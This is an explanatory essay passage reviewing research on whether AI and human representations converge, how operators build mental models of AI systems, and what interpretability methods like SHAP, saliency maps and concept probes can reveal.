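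### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a cow and a sentence about the cow are like two shadows of one object, so a network trained on images and another trained on text might learn the same structure.

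The internal numbers of two networks can't be compared one by one, because the fifth number in one has no particular relation to the fifth in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. For each captioned picture, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision network and the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. If three out of ten neighbours match, the score is 0.3.

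Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also resembled one another more than the weaker ones did.

Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations will suit all of them. A network that only has to separate cows from camels can rely on the grass in the background, but this fails if it must also describe cows on beaches. They also suggest that larger networks are better at finding the best representation, if there is one, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

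If networks converged on the structure of reality, they would become more like people only where people's representations also reflect that structure. Colour is one such case. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained on text arrange colours much as people perceive them.

The overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures, so 0.16 is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also accept that a network built for one narrow job may do better with a shortcut, and that developers often try to make systems that imitate people. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the developers' choices.

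### Which object is the odd one out?

Psychologists can study people's representations without looking inside the brain by showing them three objects and asking which is least like the other two. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk might pair with the wine instead.

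A network can take the same test. For each pair of objects, a program multiplies the corresponding numbers in their representations and adds the results. The program treats the pair with the highest total as the most similar and the remaining object as the odd one out.

Suppose a network represents each picture with two numbers, one for greenness and one for animal features. A lizard is (3, 1), a leaf is (3, 0) and a dog is (0, 2). The network scores the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their greenness numbers, multiplying their animal numbers, and adding the results. The lizard and the leaf score 9, the lizard and the dog score 2, and the leaf and the dog score 0. The network therefore picks the dog as the odd one out, while most people would probably pick the leaf.

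The largest collection of human answers, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. These objects form more than a billion possible triplets, and 12,340 people judged 4.7 million of them. People often disagree, so even an excellent model of human judgement would predict an individual's choice only about two-thirds of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million answers from each of two models. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of objects and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 pictures. They then looked for a small set of dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", that would explain each model's choices. They kept 66 for each model to match the number that earlier researchers had found in people.

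People, Gemini and GPT-3.5 shared 38 of these dimensions. However, two dimensions counted as shared if their correlation was above 0.2, and at 0.2 one explains only 4% of the variation in the other. With a threshold of 0.4, 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's matched a human one. These results are good evidence that people and models share categories, but weaker evidence that they give those categories similar weight.

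The models lacked the dimensions people had for red, white, black and tubular things, but had finer categories, such as headwear and livestock. The lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising in GPT-3.5, which had no pictures, but Gemini had no dimension for a specific colour either. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, report a similar gap for about 4,442 words. Language models without sensory experience did not recover the features of human concepts that depend on the senses and movement.

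Vision networks tend to differ from people by relying too much on appearance. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 of them. Dimensions that recurred across networks predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices. Dimensions specific to one network predicted 37% and were more closely related to low-level visual properties. The dimensions networks share are therefore closer to the ones people use, as Huh and colleagues would expect, but 42% is much nearer to guessing than to the best possible score.

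The two main models Du and colleagues studied are several generations old. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 2,171 triplets and found that it still differed notably from people.

### Training networks on human judgements

If networks do not become human-like on their own, engineers can train them towards human judgements. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started by mathematically adjusting a large vision model's representations. In the lizard example, dividing greenness by three and multiplying animal features by three would change the lizard to (1, 3), the leaf to (1, 0) and the dog to (0, 6). The lizard and the dog now score 18, and the lizard and the leaf score 1, so the network picks the leaf.

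Muttenthaler and colleagues learned the adjustment from people's THINGS answers, using both what people chose and how divided they were on each triplet. The adjusted model matched 61.7% of human choices in a test. It then answered 10 million new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained other networks on those answers. This gave them far more examples than they could have afforded to collect from people.

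They also gathered new human judgements of three kinds. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which the networks chose the same object as most people.

| Objects in the triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| From within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

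The networks could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because a majority's choice is easier to predict than an individual's. Before the additional training, standard image classifiers were good at category boundaries, which their original training had rewarded. But on broad comparisons, the weakest classifier did little better than chance.

The training also had practical benefits. In 32 of 40 tests, the networks became better at recognising a category from a single example. Their accuracy on a set of natural photographs that often mislead networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. On broad comparisons, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. An operator might find such a network easier to anticipate because it is more likely to be unsure where a person would be, but the researchers did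 not test this.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks had done before retraining on human judgements, or slightly better, but much worse than the retrained networks. Greater scale and training on language had not closed the gap with people in these 2025 models. Networks first trained for different objectives also had dissimilar representations until training on human judgements made them more alike, which is some evidence against the claim that networks converge on their own.

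*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) extends this kind of training to language models that accept images. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn against imitating people too closely, because human judgements contain mistakes and may vary between cultures.

### How much of the convergence comes from the measure?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity measures give a positive score even to two sets of random numbers, and the score rises with the number of values used to represent each item. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so a high score by chance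 is more likely with the larger networks.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture had the wrong caption. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. They repeated this many times, took the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded as a threshold, and calculated

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

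If the threshold is 0.3 and the maximum is 1, an observed score of 0.44 becomes 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2. Scores below the threshold become 0.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, *CKA*, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. The correction reduced its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. More capable language models are therefore more similar to vision models in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more similar in the overall arrangement. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may behave differently.

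Networks may also resemble each other because engineers build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. Since network size can inflate CKA, neither number reliably measures how similar the models are, but the drop after training is hard to reconcile with the simple view that learning makes networks converge.

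Resemblance to people also depends on how researchers measure it. Du and colleagues estimated which objects Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion weights, treats as similar. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgements when they used the model's odd-one-out answers, but only 0.42 when they used distances between its internal representations.

How human a language model's concepts appear also depends on the task used to test them, so a single score would hide differences between tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used a model's answers to predict people's ratings of how similar two concepts are. Lists of features that the model had produced or checked explained 89% of the variation in those ratings, while its odd-one-out choices explained 69%.

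*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a network that represents cows and one that represents grass will group the photographs the same way. A measure based on those groupings can't show whether a network represents cows or grass. The paper suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks, which would mean looking at procedures too.

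### Learning a game without the rules

In the May 2026 preprint *Reason to Play*, Csaba, Kumar and colleagues compared people's and models' representations and behaviour in the same task. Thirty-two people learned simple video games in a brain scanner and had to discover the rules by playing. Eight language models played from text descriptions that gave the objects' colours and positions but not their purposes. The models came from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 families, which makes this one of the more up-to-date comparisons.

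The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, DeepSeek V4-Pro was 0.28 away from people. Two programs that learned each game from scratch by trial and error were more than 3 away because they needed far more practice.

The language models' internal activity also predicted the players' brain activity about ten times as well as those programs' activity did, though the programs had predicted it very poorly. *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* (Lynn, 2026) reports correlations of about 0.06, which would explain less than 1% of the variation in the brain signal, though brain scans are noisy. The best predictor was a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, even though the largest Qwen model in the study had 397 billion.

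Further tests by Csaba and colleagues linked the match to how the models represented the current state of the game, rather than to planning or reasoning. According to Lynn, models without written reasoning solved far fewer levels, but the best predictor's match with brain activity held up well. Csaba and colleagues call the models "compelling computational accounts" of human decision-making, which seems too strong, because the brain evidence bears more on how the models represent a game than on how they decide what to do next.

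When people won a level again, they took a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had already written down a shorter one. For example, a model might go to a locked door, then to the key, then back to the door, instead of fetching the key first. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent from the DeepSeek models, so here greater scale did make models more like people.

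A model could play well without learning at a human pace. DeepSeek V4-Flash was the least human-like model in the number of steps it took to get a first win, but it solved 59% of levels, the second-highest share among the models. People solved 75%. The comparison with people is rough, because people moved to a new level every minute, while a model had to win twice before moving on.

Human ideas can also be easier to find in some parts of a network than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a chess network with 270 million weights. They used probes to detect six human ideas, such as a well-placed knight that is hard to drive away. The probes were often 80–85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18.

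Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes alien as it approaches a decision. A simpler possibility is that the early layers are close to the board, so a probe may be able to read patterns on it directly, while the late layers need to represent little more than the chosen move. Similarly, a person who has decided to move a knight may no longer be thinking about why. Lomasov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shani and others, which found that people and language models compress information differently. This difference could exist even where their answers agree.

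### Two-thirds of the average

Larger models can also become less like people. In a game that economists call the beauty contest, every player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If everyone works that out, the best choice is 22. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0.

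*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes *Strategizing with AI*, a study of this game by Alekseenko, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or 2025. People in an earlier experiment chose 36.73 on average. The models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, which suggests that they carried the argument further than people did.

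They would not necessarily beat people. Two-thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so in a large group of such players, a guess of 22 would do well and a guess of 3 would almost certainly lose. A player who expects people to reason as far as the theory allows will guess too low, while one who expects a model to guess like a person will usually guess too high.

With only two players, neither needs to predict what the other will choose. Two-thirds of the average is always below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number is always closer. If the choices are 0 and 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is 10 away from 0 and 20 away from 30. A player who chooses 0 can therefore never lose. Economists call such a choice a *dominant strategy*.

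The models chose low numbers in this version too, but none correctly explained why 0 is dominant. The researchers see this as a gap in basic logic. It is too early to call this a distinctively non-human mistake, because the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may leave out part of how they decided, and Dolan does not say how many people can explain the rule.

The effect of size is clearer. The researchers tested Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The smallest often guessed as high as people or higher, but as the models grew, their guesses fell below the human average towards the theoretical answer, and the largest guessed close to 0. A small model that matched people's average may not have reasoned as they did, because a poor reasoner can arrive at the same number by accident.

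The models also guessed higher when the prompt described a player who was angry or who tends not to question a first impression, as people in those groups do. A model may thus be able to imitate human play on request but play quite differently by default. The models had no money at stake, unlike people in most such experiments, and their choices depended somewhat on how the task was worded.

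## What goes wrong when an operator cannot anticipate the machine?

A player who expects a language model to guess like a person may lose the beauty contest game, but an operator who makes the same kind of mistake in a hospital or a military convoy can do much more harm. To decide when to rely on a machine and when to step in, operators need a *mental model*, a working picture of what the machine will do and when it will fail.

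*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) calls an operator's trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Operators with too little trust leave a capable system unused, and those with too much rely on a limited one for work it can't do. A person's general attitude to machines is weak evidence of whether their trust is calibrated. In a survey the paper cites, 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. That gap seems too large to be explained by a difference in how well people in the two countries understand the machines.

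Under the US Defense Department's ethics principles, people are responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, in and out of combat. An operator may therefore have to answer for a machine's decision that they could not have foreseen.

### Four requirements for a teammate

The Defense Science Board warns about machine reasoning and, in the same list, asks for four properties that would help people work with an autonomous system.

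A system is *observable* if people can see the relevant facts about its current state, and *predictable* if it gives them enough advance signs of what it will do. It is *directable* if people can correct or stop it in time, and *auditable* if it keeps a permanent, understandable record of the reasoning behind its decisions.

Suppose a soldier is driving in a convoy where some trucks have no driver. A display showing that a truck has detected a fallen tree makes the truck observable. The soldier also needs the truck to be predictable, which means knowing whether it will brake or swerve. Konaev and colleagues suggest that engineers let the soldier ask "what-if" questions, such as what a truck would do about an obstacle, and get answers in ordinary language.

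A system can have one of these properties and lack another. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was observable throughout the games it lost to the ring attack, but the estimate gave almost no warning of the loss. A language model's chain of thought is comprehensible, but it may leave out the factor that decided the answer.

Operators can also fail to anticipate a machine whose strategy is ordinary. According to the Defense Science Board, many of the airliner accidents associated with automation in the 1990s happened when the crew and the flight computer had different goals. For example, the crew might be trying to follow the descent path to the runway while the computer was carrying out a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Every airline pilot understands a go-around, but the crew did not know that the computer was performing one. A computer that reasoned more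 like a pilot would not necessarily have made this clear to them.

Systems that keep learning can also drift away from the behaviour operators expect. The Board suggests giving human teammates a training history of the system's experience and competencies, much as people use a soldier's service history and rank to judge what to expect. It also suggests that people and machines rehearse missions together, so that each forms expectations based on the other's current abilities.

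A service history reveals less about a machine than about a soldier. A soldier's record is informative partly because people who can do one job can usually do similar ones. KataGo's record would have listed a great many wins without revealing its trouble with rings. Rehearsal seems more promising, provided that it includes situations where the machine fails and that people can learn from those failures.

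### Learning when Marvin is wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this kind of learning with an online game. Players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and a program called Marvin recommended an answer. A player who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

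The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defect. Players could learn only to predict when Marvin would fail, using visible features such as colour, shape and size. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about the blue circles, the player made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of this player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

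Each condition had 25 players. Teams scored more when Marvin's errors followed a single rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell when players could see more features of each object, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

Whether players improved also depended on how consistent Marvin's errors were. In three conditions, Marvin was always right about objects outside the faulty group and wrong about 70%, 85% or 100% of those inside it. The share of players who made the best choice rose as these games went on. In a fourth condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside, and the share stayed close to 50%.

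Players in the fourth condition also had less to gain from finding the rule. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the faulty group earned 4 cents every time in the other conditions, but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average in the fourth. Some players may have found the rule and decided it was barely worth following.

The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have excluded people who tried hard but never found the rule, so the results could make the task look easier than it is. The game also gave feedback after every decision, whereas a doctor who uses a program to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days may have to wait a month to learn if the prediction was right.

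Unfamiliar reasoning can make a consistent machine look inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases the machine distinguishes may look identical to the person, who then cannot see why it succeeds on one and fails on the next. An X-ray classifier that responds to patterns too faint for a radiologist to see could follow a fixed rule and still seem to fail at random. Evidence from Marvin's fourth condition suggests that the radiologist might work with it for a long time and learn very little about when to overrule it.

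### A better program and a worse team

An operator who has learned a machine's faults can lose the benefit of that knowledge when the developer updates the machine. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives an example. A doctor uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

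Suppose a doctor uses a program that advises her on 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. She double-checks its advice on the younger patients and catches 45 of the errors, so 5 get through. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients, where she accepts the advice without checking. Four times as many errors now get through, even though the program makes fewer than half as many. She also keeps double-checking the advice on the 800 younger patients, which no longer contains any errors.

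To test this, the researchers had people play 150 rounds with Marvin and updated it at round 75, which raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, and their scores improved. For example, a Marvin that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These players scored lower than those whose Marvin never changed, because they had to learn again which objects it got wrong.

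The payoffs help explain this result. A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update was therefore worth at most 15 cents, less than the cost of accepting one wrong answer. Players might have made up the loss in a longer game or with a bigger gain in accuracy. The experiment shows that an update can harm a team for a while, and how much depends on the penalty for each mistake.

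Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means that an update introduced no new errors. To see what scores ordinary training produces, researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using records of criminal reoffending, loan repayment and deaths in hospital. The second classifier was always better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

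The lowest score may reflect a drop in overall accuracy. If the second classifier got only 40% of the first one's successes right, it could match the first one's overall accuracy only if the first was right at most 62.5% of the time. Ranking patients by risk and giving each one the right label are different tasks, so the second classifier may have become better at ranking but worse at labelling.

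Low scores are unsurprising, because the ordinary loss takes no account of what an earlier version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a term for this:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

With λ set to 1, a mistake on an example the old version got right counts double. They found that developers could often make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility very high eventually made the classifier worse.

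A high compatibility score does not guarantee that an update is safe for a particular operator. In the example with 1,000 patients, the old version was right about 950 and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is nearly 98%. But the doctor trusts the program on all of the remaining 20. Bansal and colleagues distinguish an update that introduces no new errors anywhere from one that introduces none where a given user relies on the system. A developer with thousands of customers will find the second kind hard to verify, because that requires knowing where each customer trusts the system.

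### Judging a model by one good answer

Marvin did one job, but people can ask a language model almost anything, so they have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. A person who can solve problems in multivariable calculus can almost certainly solve single-variable ones, which students learn first. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that gets arithmetic and multivariable calculus right but always fails at single-variable calculus.

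Suppose a model can solve two of three kinds of problem. A user who saw it do well might give it all three, and if there were equal numbers of each, it would get two-thirds of them right. A weaker model that could do only arithmetic would get everything right if its user gave it only arithmetic. The more capable model could therefore perform worse in use, because its successes led the user to give it problems it couldn't solve.

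To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's predictions about the other. The changes that did occur followed a pattern, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict which pairs would change someone's mind, with an AUC of 0.81.

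They used this small model to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, then scored those expectations against the models' real answers. If a model got a question right, the score was the person's confidence in it. If it got the question wrong, the score was the person's doubt multiplied by a penalty. They then rescaled the average so that perfect foresight would score 1. A low penalty represents a user who will try the model when it is more likely than not to be right, and a high one a user who needs to be 99% sure.

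GPT-4 scored the highest of the eight models with the low penalty (0.569) and the lowest with the high penalty (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes carry a high penalty. But with the high penalty, all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the evidence for ranking them is weak.

Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.5 whatever the penalty. People's estimated expectations were only slightly better than that for GPT-4 with the low penalty, and clearly worse for every model with the high penalty. People had little idea which questions a model would get wrong, and they tended to expect correct answers too often. However, they based each judgement on a single answer, often to an unrelated question, and these models are now several generations old.

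*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a broader version of the mistake, which it calls a *fallacy of composition*. People see a system do very well at a narrow task and infer that it is competent at untested ones. Such an inference about a person is often sound, because many human skills draw on the same general abilities.

People also expect machines to share their preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted an AI system's choices. They tended to expect it to choose as people in general would, and as they themselves would. The researchers found no evidence that experience with such systems much changed people's tendency to expect their own choices. People projected their choices onto other people about as much, so the habit seems to be general and not specific to machines.

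### Do strange errors put people off?

If people expect an AI to find the same tasks easy and hard as humans do, its failure at an easy task should damage their confidence more than its failure at a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

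Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, which was not a significant difference. Earlier experiments that Anthis and colleagues cite had found that people judge a system less accurate after it fails at something easy. Here, a similar effect appeared mainly in people's general expectations of AI, which fell more after failures on easy diagrams.

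The failure rate itself also had little effect on the bids. An attempt is worth 45 cents with a tool that works 90% of the time and 25 cents with one that works half the time, a difference of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do it well.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's response to a machine with uneven abilities depends on whether its pattern of successes matches what they expected and on how clearly they can see the pattern. In their experiment, a pattern of failing on simple tasks was as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones. This fits the results with Marvin. Its errors on small circles made no human sense, but players could learn to work around them because the rule was short and reliable.

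An operator's sense of difficulty may be a useful guide to a machine's performance on some kinds of work, even if it is a very poor guide on others. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right, but the models did better on predictions that people had rated as easier.

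Asking the model in advance is not a reliable alternative. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they might do better if allowed to reason first.

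### Is a good record enough?

A pocket calculator is nothing like a person, and few people could explain how it works. Anthis and colleagues point out that people still rely on calculators without hesitation, because calculators do what users expect. Perhaps operators of more complicated machines also need thorough testing and a low error rate more than an explanation of how the machine decides.

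Marvin's payoffs show the strength of this argument. When Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts everything breaks even, and perfect knowledge of its faults is worth 3.2 cents a round. If Marvin were right 99% of the time, accepting everything would earn 3.8 cents a round, and perfect knowledge would add only 0.16 cents, too little for most people to bother studying its remaining errors.

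The conclusion changes when mistakes are expensive. If each wrong answer cost $16 instead of 16 cents, a player who accepted every answer from the 99% version would lose about 12 cents a round, so knowing when to overrule it would be worth a great deal.

An error rate also applies only to conditions like those of the test. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. According to investigators cited by Konaev and colleagues, the system had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations. It was much worse at recognising people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by crossing away from a junction or walking beside a bicycle.

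The problem is more severe in military systems. The Defense Science Board notes that companies can often simplify a machine's decisions by arranging its surroundings, as in a warehouse, while armed forces must operate wherever they are sent, against opponents who are trying to make the machine fail. It recommends that teams acting as the enemy attack a design at every stage of its development and use. It also warns that testing has to continue if a system keeps learning, because the tests it passed at the start will no longer be adequate.

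Knowing something about a machine's strategy makes testing more effective, because it suggests where to look. Engineers can't test every possible scan, but if they knew that the pneumonia program was recognising which hospital a scan came from, they would know to try it on scans from a new hospital.

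## Which interpretability methods can reveal an unexpected strategy?

Engineers cannot test for a strategy such as the pneumonia program's recognition of hospitals until somebody discovers it, which is harder for researchers who don't already suspect it. One useful way to compare interpretability methods is therefore by whether they can show people something they did not already have a name for. Some methods need a list of candidate concepts and can only confirm or reject those. Others start from the network, and people then interpret the results.

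### Sharing out a prediction

*Feature attribution* methods score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, or *saliency map*. The user doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, so a metal token in the corner of an X-ray should show up on the map if it affects the diagnosis.

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, approximates *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a program scores X-rays for pneumonia. It gives 10 to an X-ray with neither a cloudy patch in the lung nor a metal token, 40 to one with only the token, 30 to one with only the patch, and 80 to one with both. Adding the token first raises the score by 30, and the patch then raises it by 40. Adding the patch first raises it by 20, and the token then raises it by 50. A feature's Shapley value is its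 average contribution over all possible orders, so the token gets 40 and the patch gets 30. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually estimates the values.

The two values add up to 70, the difference between the final score of 80 and the starting score of 10. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method with this property *complete*. They call a method *linear* if, for any model that adds up the separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

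These properties can make the scores misleading. Suppose a hospital's model predicts risk from temperature alone. The predicted risk is 10 at the baseline of 37 °C, rises steadily to 50 at 39 °C, then falls steadily to 10 at 41 °C. At 40 °C it is 30, so a complete method must give temperature an attribution of +20. A doctor might conclude from this that a higher temperature would raise the predicted risk, when it would actually lower the risk. At 41 °C the attribution is 0, although a slightly lower temperature would raise the predicted risk.

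Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, people using a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing when they predict how the model would respond to a change in a feature. Two models can have identical attributions and behave in opposite ways near the case in question. The proof concerns the worst case, so the method might still work on a particular hospital's model, but they also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. They cite researchers who took near-zero Shapley values as proof that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on its survival results.

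The recommended alternative is to change the feature, run the model again and repeat this many times. This measures the feature's effect directly, but someone has to choose which feature to change. A researcher who has never thought about metal tokens will not try removing one. Attribution may therefore be more useful for suggesting which features to test than for confirming that they matter.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two blood tests almost always rise and fall together. One copy of a model might rely on the first test, and another copy, trained with a different random seed, might rely on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both copies will be wrong about at least one of them. A surprising feature may therefore appear at the top of a ranking because of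 the seed.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

A heat map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an image classifier trained on ImageNet with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so an explanation of its decisions should have changed too.

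Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed when researchers randomised parts of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same however much was randomised. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, even though the labels no longer depended on the digits' shapes.

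Integrated Gradients gave a more confusing result. Randomising the weights quickly scrambled which pixels counted for a label and which counted against it, but a bird in the photograph remained visible in the map. This happens because the method multiplies a sum of gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the background of a handwritten digit and the baseline are both 0, every background pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit's outline always appears. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which involves no training, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

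*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that these results depend on the images used. When a photograph has one prominent object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper instead uses images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, where only one determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Failing the original tests is therefore not enough reason to discard a method, although the tests do show that a plausible map is not evidence of a correct explanation.

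Knowing where a network looked is sometimes enough to reveal its strategy. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answered questions about photographs by examining one small patch at a time. To decide whether a room had drapes, it looked first towards the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to look for a window. In the training photographs, windows with drapes were apparently often in bedrooms.

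The researchers could work this out because they recognised the bed. A highlighted ear on a photograph of a cat is harder to interpret, because the network might be using the ear's shape, the texture of the fur or a pattern too faint to see. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) also point out in *FaCT* that attribution shows where the important features are but not which concepts the model uses. An attribution map may be even less helpful for a classifier that detects race from a chest X-ray, since the signal is spread over most of the image.

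### Asking for concepts by name

A *concept probe* tests whether a network's representation contains a particular concept. Researchers have used probes to test for king safety in AlphaZero and for race in diagnostic networks. Training a probe requires examples labelled with the concept, so researchers must already have a way to recognise it. A hundred accurate probes could make a network seem well understood even if it bases its decisions on something that none of them tests for.

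A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept the probe detects. Researchers can check by erasing information about the concept from the network's activations and seeing whether the output changes, but this is difficult when the same activations also carry other information.

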